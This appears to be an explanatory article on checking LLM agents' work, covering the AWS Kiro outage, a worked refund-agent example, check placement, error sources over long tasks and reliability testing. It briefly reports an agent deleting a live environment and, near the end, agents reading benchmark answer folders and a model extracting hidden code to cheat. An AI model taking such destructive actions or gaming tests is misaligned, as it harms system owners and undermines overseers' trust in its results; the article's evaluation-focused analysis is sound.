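# Checking the work of LLM agents: automated validation, second-model review and human sign-off

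## What an agent does and where its work can be checked

An agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text) run in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again until it stops. Companies use agents to change software, answer customers, search records and pay out money. Because an agent acts as well as writes, its mistakes can take effect before anyone has seen them. The people who run agents therefore check their work using tests in ordinary code, a second language model that reviews the first, and human approval. These checks differ considerably in what they catch and what they cost. When a check happens during the agent's work matters about as much as who or what does the checking.

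### The Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter who said that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in mid-December 2025. They said Kiro deleted and recreated the environment in which the system ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire reported their account alongside Amazon's reply.

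The outage did modest damage. It affected Cost Explorer, a calculator customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China. An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that the disruption was brief (Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh).

Amazon disputes the cause. In a public post, it blamed "misconfigured access controls", saying that the engineer's role had permissions it should not have had and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "It was a coincidence that AI tools were involved." Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* adds that Kiro inherited the engineer's overly broad permissions, so the deletion went through without the approval from several people that a large change normally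 needs. This detail comes from a small outlet's retelling, which is thin sourcing, but it fits Amazon's own explanation.

The two explanations are largely compatible, because the outage required both an agent that chose a drastic action and permissions that allowed it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. That doesn't make the agent incidental, since a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let it resolve the problem without intervention. Nobody can say whether a human engineer would have chosen to delete everything. For anyone who runs an agent, blame matters less than the fact that nothing checked the agent's choice before it took effect.

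Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers use). The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access as well as a person's.

People often connect this story with a second one. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site, a separate business from AWS, had several outages, one of them about six hours long. The Financial Times then reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact. Amazon denied to Fortune that the rule exists, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*. It repeated the denial in a second public post, where it also said that one of these incidents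 involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code.

The internal documents are hard to reconcile with that. CNBC and the Financial Times both saw a version that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the reference was deleted before the meeting for which Amazon had prepared the document. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, also announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon therefore probably did tighten its controls to some extent, but a newspaper and the company still disagree about whether this ever included sign-off by rank. The episode is poor evidence that large firms have gone back to human approval for AI-assisted work.

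### One run of a refund agent

Kiro's record of that day is not public, and a simpler agent shows the mechanics better. Take an online shop that gives an agent three tools: one looks up an order, one retrieves the refund policy, one pays a refund. A customer writes that the kettle in her order arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. (The shop and all its figures are an illustration.) The run then goes like this:

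1. **Request.** An ordinary program that surrounds the model puts together one long text, with the shop's standing instructions, a description of the three tools and the customer's message, and feeds it to the model.
2. **Plan.** The model writes out what it will do: find the order, confirm that the kettle was in it, check the time limit, refund the kettle, tell the customer.
3. **First tool call.** A tool call is a structured request to other software. Here the model outputs the name of the lookup tool and the order number. The surrounding program runs the lookup and appends the result to the text: a kettle at $40, a toaster at $60, delivered 12 days ago.
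4. **Second tool call.** The model requests the refund policy. The result comes back: the shop refunds damaged items within 30 days, and only the damaged item.
5. **Third tool call.** The model requests a refund of $40 on that order. The payment system reports success.
6. **Final answer.** The model writes to the customer that $40 is on its way. This output contains no further tool call, so the program ends the loop.

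Engineers call the full record of such a run, with every message, tool call and result, its trajectory.

The model only produces text, and the surrounding program turns some of that text into payments. A tool call is a proposal until the program executes it, so the program can always hold it back. The permissions also belong to the program, or to the account it runs under. An agent that runs under an engineer's account can do whatever that account allows, intended or not. According to Amazon, this is how a routine fix could end in a deletion.

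Suppose that in step 5 the model had requested $100, the price of the whole order. The order exists, the amount does not exceed what the customer paid, and the payment system reports success as before. The customer gets a polite message, and no log shows an error. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that raises no error and looks like success. Such failures have several causes and are more likely in long tasks. Nothing in the loop as described would alert anyone to this one, which matters when deciding where to place checks.

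### Four places for a check

The plan is the earliest place to check an agent's work. The agent hasn't acted yet, so little is lost by discarding a bad plan. If the refund agent proposes to refund everything in the order, a reviewer can stop it there. ETN's *AWS tuo agenttikoodarinsa kaikkien käyttöön* describes how Kiro drafts requirements, a plan and a task list before it writes code, which suits this kind of check. But a plan can leave out details that matter, such as the amount of a refund. "Refund the kettle" is a fine plan, and the agent can still follow it with a call for $100. The agent may also depart from an approved plan if it meets something unexpected in step 3.

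A check just before an action examines the exact call the agent is about to make, including the order, amount and account. This is the last chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect. However, the call alone often doesn't contain enough information to judge the action. A $40 refund on a $40 kettle looks correct, but it is wrong if another agent paid the same claim an hour ago, which the check can only detect by consulting the payment history. The check also delays every action it covers, which is tolerable for a few payments but much less so for hundreds of file edits.

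After an action, the check can compare what happened with what should have happened. The shop's software reads the payment ledger and confirms that $40, not $100, left the account. This catches faults that inspecting the call could not reveal, such as a payment system that ran the same request twice. It also keeps an error from carrying into the next step, because the model treats each result as correct and builds on it. The check prevents harm only if someone can reverse the action. The shop may be able to recover an excess refund. AWS could recreate its environment, but it took 13 hours.

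The last place to check is the finished work, where a reviewer can see the whole trajectory and the final answer. This gives the fullest view, but it comes too late to stop a payment the agent has already made. Sometimes the system's owner can solve this by delaying the consequential step until after the review. A coding agent can work on a copy of the software and submit its changes in one bundle, which takes effect only when somebody accepts it. A refund agent could likewise queue its payments until evening, which would let the shop compare the day's refunds but make customers wait longer.

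Real systems check work in several of these places at once. AWS has open-sourced Kiro Crew, an internal tool that runs several agents on long jobs while the developer is away. More than 39,000 people at Amazon adopted it in under six months. According to ETN, it has checkpoints and validations along the way, blocks some commands by default, uses a sandbox (an enclosed area of the computer that limits what the agent can reach) and keeps a signed log for later inspection.

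### Code, a second model, a person

A code check is a test by ordinary software that always gives the same result for the same input. For the refund agent, it might require that the order belongs to the customer who is writing, that the amount does not exceed the price of the item she complained about, and that no earlier refund exists. The check is quick and inexpensive to run, and its author can state exactly what it will and won't let through. But it covers only conditions that someone thought to write down and that software can look up in a definite form. It is hard to write a rule for telling whether a customer's message describes a cracked kettle or a change of mind.

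A model reviewer is a language model that judges another model's output or proposed action. The shop could give it the customer's message, the policy and the proposed refund, and ask whether the refund is right. The main reason to use one is that it can handle loosely worded complaints and cases nobody foresaw. It is less predictable than the code check, and may give a different verdict on the same input on another day. If it is built much like the agent, it may also misread a message in the same way.

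Human sign-off is a person's explicit approval, required before an action takes effect. A person can find out things that aren't in the trajectory, such as by calling the customer, and can take responsibility for the decision, which software can't. People are also slow, expensive and limited in number, and how well they review has to be measured. The Stack's complaint about AWS's peer review applies to any sign-off rule. It is hard to know what a rule would have stopped unless it specifies who approves, which actions need approval and what the approver can see. Reading a sample of last week's refunds is also useful, but it is an audit rather than sign-off because the refunds have already been made.

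### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well any of these checks performs. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs or harmful actions that the check stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs or harmless actions that it stops. Suppose that the refund agent proposes 1,000 refunds, that 50 of them are wrong, and that a check produces these counts (again an illustration):

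| | Check stops it | Check lets it through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong refunds | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct refunds | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| All refunds | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 80% (40 out of 50), and the false-alarm rate is 4% (38 out of 950). The share of issued refunds that are wrong falls from 5% to about 1.1% (10 out of 922).

Judging a check requires both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. A check that stops everything has a catch rate of 100% but is useless, because its false-alarm rate is also 100%. Overall accuracy, which vendors and researchers often quote, can hide both rates. The check in the table gives the right verdict on 952 refunds out of 1,000, or 95.2%. A check that approved every refund would catch no errors but would still be right on 950, or 95.0%.

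The share of stopped refunds that are actually wrong depends on the agent's error rate as well as the check's rates. In the table, 40 of the 78 stopped refunds are wrong, or about half. If the agent improved until only 5 refunds in 1,000 were wrong and the check stayed the same, the check would stop 4 wrong refunds and about 40 correct ones. About ten in eleven stops would then be false alarms, and the person handling them would have good reason to start approving them without checking.

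Both rates give every case the same weight, whatever its size. The shop can tolerate missing 10 wrong refunds of $5 each, but an 80% catch rate is not good enough if one of the 10 is for $50,000. Someone also has to establish which refunds were actually wrong before filling in the table, and for silent failures that is most of the work.

### Output that a person reads, and output that acts

In one of Amazon's March incidents, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Having a person read the advice didn't prevent the mistake, but the engineer had time to question it and could have checked it elsewhere before acting. In the December incident involving Kiro, by contrast, the agent's choice went straight to the live system, according to the Financial Times.

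When an agent's output triggers an action directly, there is no reader who might notice a mistake first, so whoever runs the agent has to add a check deliberately. A draft can be checked at any point before somebody relies on it, but a check on a payment has to finish before the payment does. Software can pass on a doubtful text with a warning, since the reader can weigh it. A doubtful payment has to wait, because nobody would read the warning before the payment went through. Mistakes can also be repeated many times. An agent that has misread the refund policy can pay the wrong amount several hundred times before anyone checks the ledger, whereas a wrong sentence in a draft misleads one reader.

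Only consequential actions need this care, meaning those that are hard or impossible to undo, or that affect someone's money, health, job or rights. When the refund agent looks up an order, the action is not consequential, and holding it for approval would waste everybody's time. Paying the refund is consequential. So is sending the closing message to the customer, because nobody reads it before it goes out and it can promise her money. An agent's draft of a court filing is only text while a lawyer still has to read and submit it, but if the agent has the password to the court's filing system and can submit the draft itself, doing so is a consequential action.

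## Why outputs are wrong, and why they get worse over long tasks

A refund agent that pays $100 for a $40 kettle could have gone wrong in several ways. The model might have invented a price because the lookup returned none. It might have produced a number that it would have avoided in nine runs out of ten. In a longer job, it might have misread an order forty steps earlier and relied on that mistake in later steps. Or the model might have behaved just as it did last month, but someone had changed the payment tool. The log can look similar in each case, but the causes need different remedies, and newer models have reduced some of them far more than others.

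### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Researchers call a plausible but invented statement a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The errors start in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. A model that has seen enough words rarely misspells one, because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. It still learns that a date comes after "was born on", so it supplies one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, right after pretraining, a model's error rate on facts without a pattern should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training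 text. If one birthday in five appears just once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the training text has no errors and that the model's probabilities match that text, which pretraining tends to produce. Real training text contains mistakes, so real models may do worse.

Companies then train the model further, partly to remove such inventions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests companies compete on work against this by rewarding guesses. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores higher even when p is 1%. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this right-or-wrong grading.

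Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a guess that is 60% likely to be right, the scores work out like this:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of the guess |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
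| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues prove their claim about pretraining, but their claim about grading is a plausible argument from incentives, and they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it invents less. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists other explanations, including a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right on every possible input, and evidence that the people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them. These explanations can all be true at once. Fabrication is still avoidable in principle. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, return "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent anything, though it would be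 of limited use as an assistant.

An agent can have even less opportunity than a chatbot to say that it doesn't know something. If the shop's refund tool requires a delivery date and the lookup returned none, the model can't enter "unknown" unless the tool's designer allowed for it, but the tool will accept a made-up date in the right format.

Some errors come from a poor method rather than missing knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models process text in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Models trained to do this are called thinking or reasoning models, and they have solved some of the problems of long tasks.

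### What retrieval leaves behind

The usual defence against fabrication is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. The refund agent does this when it fetches the shop's policy. Vendors of legal research software once promised that retrieval would eliminate invented citations. Magesh and Surani (2024) tested that promise in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study of products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools did better than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot, but each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

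Those products are more than two years old, so their rates don't describe current tools. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cited the same range in June 2026, which suggests that no newer measurement has replaced it.

A model that retrieves documents can still make errors because the search can return the wrong document, the model can misstate the right one, or the collection itself can be wrong. In June 2023 a New York judge sanctioned lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases, and attached one of the fake cases to his opinion as an exhibit. According to UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, initially loaded the full text of that case, including links to other fake cases. They removed it within a few days, but until then a retrieval tool could have accurately quoted an invented case from a respected source.

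By early June 2026, a database kept by the scholar Damien Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases in which a court reported improper use of generative AI in a filing. This count shows that the problem is widespread, but it isn't an error rate. Nobody knows how many filings contained fabrications that went unnoticed, or how many of the listed filings came from tools with retrieval.

### Different answers to the same request

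A model doesn't choose its next word outright. It assigns a probability to every possible token (a word or piece of a word), and the surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, when the refund agent reaches the amount, the model gives 90% to "40" and 8% to "100". About one run in twelve will then refund the whole order, with the same customer, policy and instructions. (These figures are an illustration.)

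A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which makes the answer more consistent but no more correct. If the model gives "100" the highest probability, the agent will overpay every time.

Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical runs, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the way they group a sum can change the total. In standard arithmetic on most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server handles many customers' requests together and may group its sums differently depending on how busy it is. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards follows from that choice.

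*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured how much a model's scores vary by running each instruction ten times and comparing a good run (the 90th percentile) with a bad one (the 10th). When GPT-4o received the whole instruction at once, the gap was about 18 points out of 100 at the default temperature and 3 at zero. When it received the instruction over several messages, the gap was still about 30 points with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user. GPT-4o is an old model, but the contrast makes sense because each reply in a conversation affects what comes next, so a small early difference can grow. An agent's run has the same structure. An average score hides this variation, so some tests report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task.

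### Small error rates over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and all n steps of a task have to be right, it completes the task with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks, rising to 90% at 99.9% per step.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to one half. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of short questions, lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

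The formula assumes that p stays constant, that each step succeeds or fails independently, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Real agents break all three assumptions. They often do better than p^n because many errors are easy to notice and repair. When a mistyped command fails, for example, the agent reads the error message and tries again. The average success rate also falls more slowly with task length when some tasks are harder than others. If an agent makes no errors in half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right in the other half, its average is 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks rather than the 37% that the formula gives, because many of the errors occur in tasks that would have failed anyway.

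Agents also do worse than p^n when p, the accuracy per step, falls during the run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine models on four artificial tasks of different lengths. A p^n-type curve fitted the results best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations, but within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every run with four links, 20% of runs with eight and 7% with sixteen.

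Those are older models, and Mittal wrongly projects 42% success over 8 steps from a per-step reliability of 61%, when 0.61^8 is about 2%. The measured decline is better evidence than the projections. Anyone who uses p^n to plan a deployment should treat it as a rough guide and measure success on tasks as long as those the agent will face.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues devised a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge and is hard only because it is long. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

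To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave the models doctored transcripts of earlier turns, varying the share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free transcript, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work in which accuracy fell with longer input even when the extra text was blank space. But the more errors Sinha and colleagues put into the transcript, the less accurate the models became. Models with over 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free transcript but still got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues suspect this happens because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

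Thinking models largely lack this weakness, at least in this task. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Thinking also let models do much more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers while staying at least 80% accurate, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. Large models that had to answer without working through intermediate steps failed beyond about six. Adding numbers is a narrow test, so it is less clear how far these results apply to agents that act on real systems.

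Deleting errors from an agent's history can keep them from causing more errors, but it doesn't undo their effects outside the history. Removing earlier turns helped the non-thinking models in the running-sum task, where the mistakes existed only in the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the record of a mistake from its effects and reports the result stated in its title. Suppose the refund agent has wrongly paid $100 and someone deletes the payment from its history. The money is still gone, and the agent may well pay again because it can't see the first payment. Shortening the history can also remove intermediate work that the agent needs. In Mittal's tests, success fell faster with the number of steps when the models saw only a shortened history.

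### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People seldom say everything they want in their first message. Laban and Hayashi took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, and split each into pieces. For example, one piece of a school problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs was that two melt every 15 minutes. A language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower than with the complete instruction. Models given all the pieces as a list in a single message kept 95% of their original score, so the splitting itself did little harm.

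Laban and Hayashi found that the models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on that first answer after later messages had made it wrong. Scores in the best runs fell only modestly, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The two thinking models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others, so thinking, which fixed the errors in the running sums, did not help here. Repeating all the user's information in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, well below the 93 it reached with the complete instruction.

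Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment with five models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the drop varied considerably by task and model, and models that did better on complete instructions did not always hold up better in conversation. Li and colleagues then replaced each of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the replacement also discarded any useful work in those replies. The researchers also picked 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. A few particular replies may therefore cause much of the damage, which would explain why replacing every reply helps so little.

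Other results are similarly mixed. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests how well assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5's performance remained nearly stable as the history grew, while that of the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B fell by 98%. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score dropped from 75 on the first question to 59 on the next, though follow-up questions may simply be harder. Retrieval improved the answers in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), but with every retrieval method the models still did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces. Users should therefore give an agent its whole task in one message when they can.

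### Damage to a document over many edits

A model can also spoil long work without any conversation. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, collected real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation, and wrote pairs of editing tasks that cancel out. For example, one task was to split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, and its counterpart was to merge the files back in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger. Each model made ten round trips, or 20 edits, and software written for each field then scored how much of the original content had survived.

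| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Across all 19 models, the average loss after 20 edits was 50%. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a short trial would not have shown the difference. Every edit took place in a fresh session, where the model couldn't see its earlier replies, so errors carried over through the document itself.

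Single runs tend to fail suddenly, even though the average curve looks smooth. Laban and colleagues found that a document usually survived most round trips almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. These sudden failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. GPT 5.4 had at least one of them in 14% of runs by the second edit and in 55% by the twentieth. If every round trip had carried the same 14% risk, the figure by the twentieth edit would have been about 78%. The actual figure was probably lower because some documents are much easier to damage than others. The same kind of variation makes p^n too pessimistic for a mixed set of tasks.

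Weaker models did most of their damage by deleting content, while the strongest did most of theirs by corrupting content they kept. A missing page is easier to notice than a recipe in which 200 grams of butter have become 800, so better models may leave fewer errors, but ones that are harder to find.

Longer documents lowered scores. GPT 5.4 ended at 91 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 60 with 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from its input raised its usual final score from 71.5 to 77.8. The four models tested with tools for reading files, writing files and running code lost a further 6 points on average, partly because they still rewrote most files by hand instead of using code.

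How much this matters for everyday work is open to dispute. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification of the paper, describes the benchmark as a stress test with a simplified tool set-up and very little human checking between steps. It says that production systems can reduce the damage by verifying edits as they go, which is reasonable, but it gives no measurements of such systems. The loss in Python code averaged under 1%, according to Microsoft, and 17 of the 19 models did no meaningful damage. Models have also improved quickly, from GPT 4o's score of 14.7 to GPT 5.4's 71.5 in 16 months. The safest reading is that long unattended editing works well for Python but remains risky in most other fields until someone tests the particular model and type of document.

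### Changes outside the model

An agent that worked last month can fail today because a tool it uses has changed, even if the model has not. Suppose the supplier of the shop's payment tool changes the unit for amounts from cents to dollars. The agent still writes 4000 for a $40 refund, and the tool now treats this as $4,000. A limit on the amount might stop it. If the unit changed from dollars to cents instead, the agent would still write 40, and the tool would pay the customer 40 cents and report success.

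Data can also go out of date without warning, as the internal wiki did in one of Amazon's March incidents. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) gave small models evidence for a task along with an outdated note of the kind one agent might leave for another. When the input also contained a current note, the stronger models followed it. Without one, all the models tended to adopt the outdated conclusion, and their accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points. The largest models may cope better, but any model will struggle to tell that a document is out of date if nothing in its input indicates this, and dates on documents help only if someone keeps them correct.

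A new version of a model can also do worse on some tasks, even if it is better overall. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect the exact conditions attached to information they receive, for example by copying an access code without altering a character or using it before it expires. On tasks that required exact copying, the score fell from 0.80 with GPT-5 to 0.47 with its successor, GPT-5.1. In another task, the agent had to wait because a service limited how often it could ask for data. GPT-4o passed 80% of the time, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never passed because they kept retrying until they had used up their allowance. A company that lets its supplier upgrade the model automatically could therefore lose a behaviour it depends on, so it is safer to stay on a fixed version and rerun its own tests before switching.

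## Measuring an agent's reliability before depending on it

Published scores are a weak guide to how an agent will do on one company's work, because success varies widely between jobs that look alike. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone on the company's research tasks succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. An average of the three would have been far too low for monitoring and too high for the other two. Anyone who wants to depend on an agent therefore has to test it on the work it will be given.

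### A test in six steps

The procedure below adapts the one used to compare models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026). The shop and its refund agent are again an illustration.

1. Collect real tasks. The shop picks 100 past refund requests, in roughly the mix in which they arrive, and someone who knows the policy writes down the right result for each.
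2. Run every task several times on a copy of the shop's systems, so that no money moves. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times.
3. Reword the requests without changing their meaning, so that "my kettle arrived cracked" becomes "the kettle you sent is broken". The researchers used five rewordings per task.
4. Make the tools misbehave. Some lookups time out or return an error, and others deliver dates in a new format or fields in a different order. The researchers set the probability of a fault at 20%.
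5. Ask the agent after each run how confident it is, as a percentage, that it did the task correctly, and record the answer next to the result.
6. Grade each failure by the harm it would have done. The researchers weighted violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. In a plain average, a refund that is a dollar short counts as much as one paid to a stranger.

The test itself also needs checking. One of the Princeton benchmarks was τ-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an airline or a shop for refunds and changes. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Dropping the faulty tasks raised the agents' measured accuracy and also made their confidence look more realistic, because an agent that does a task correctly and says so will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

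Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the study, reports that agents could find the answers to its other benchmark, GAIA, in a folder they could read and in online copies of the benchmark, which they often went straight to. The researchers have since blocked access to both. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A company should therefore keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and read the trajectories of some successes as well as the failures.

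### Two agents that both average 80%

Suppose that the shop tests two agents and each succeeds in 80% of its runs. The steady agent always succeeds on the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the remaining fifth. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, each time it tries. Their averages are identical, but their pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts at the same task, is not. If an agent's chance of success on task t is p_t, and there are T tasks, then

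pass^k = (p_1^k + p_2^k + … + p_T^k) / T

For the erratic agent, every p_t is 0.8, so pass^3 is 0.8^3, or about 51%. For the steady agent, every p_t is either 1 or 0. Cubing leaves those values unchanged, so its pass^3 equals its success rate on a single run.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^3 (all three attempts succeed) | 80% | 51% |
| pass^8 (all eight attempts succeed) | 80% | 17% |
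| pass@3 (at least one of three succeeds) | 80% | 99% |

The last row shows why the symbol matters. By pass@k, the erratic agent looks much better than the steady one. That measure suits someone who can try three times, recognise a good answer and discard the others, but the shop pays each refund only once, so it can't choose among attempts.

If the steady agent's failures all involve orders paid partly with gift cards, the shop can send those orders to its staff and let the agent handle the rest, where it makes no mistakes. Any of the erratic agent's refunds might be wrong, so the shop has to check all of them. Dividing the work this way is possible only if somebody can recognise a hard task before the steady agent starts it. If the failures had no visible feature in common, the shop would know how the agent does on the 100 test tasks but not which new requests to send to staff.

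Real agents fall between perfectly steady and perfectly erratic. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5 four times on each of τ-bench's retail tasks. It succeeded in 79% of runs, and it succeeded all four times on 58% of tasks (its pass^4). A perfectly steady agent, which always succeeds or always fails on a given task, would have had a pass^4 of 79%. A perfectly erratic one, with a 79% chance of success on every run, would have had 39%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar mixture for GPT-5 on software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

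With few runs per task, it is easy to mistake luck for reliability. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will still succeed in five runs out of five about a third of the time. Raising the observed success rate to the power k also overestimates pass^k on average, especially when there are few runs. If the agent succeeded in 4 runs out of 5, cubing 4/5 gives a pass^3 of 51%. A better estimate is the share of all possible groups of three runs in which all three succeeded. Five runs form 10 such groups, and 4 of them contain only successes, which gives 40%.

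### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Besides the 26 airline tasks, they used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. They divided reliability into four dimensions and measured these with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

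| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in every run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Share of normal accuracy that remains when tools fail; when data formats change; when someone rewords the task |
| Predictability | Calibration; ranking of successes above failures by confidence; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation; mildness of the violations that occur |

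If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)^2. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An earlier preprint of the study used a formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The researchers corrected the mistake after readers noticed it, but consistency figures from the preprint are still in circulation and are unreliable.

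The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average.

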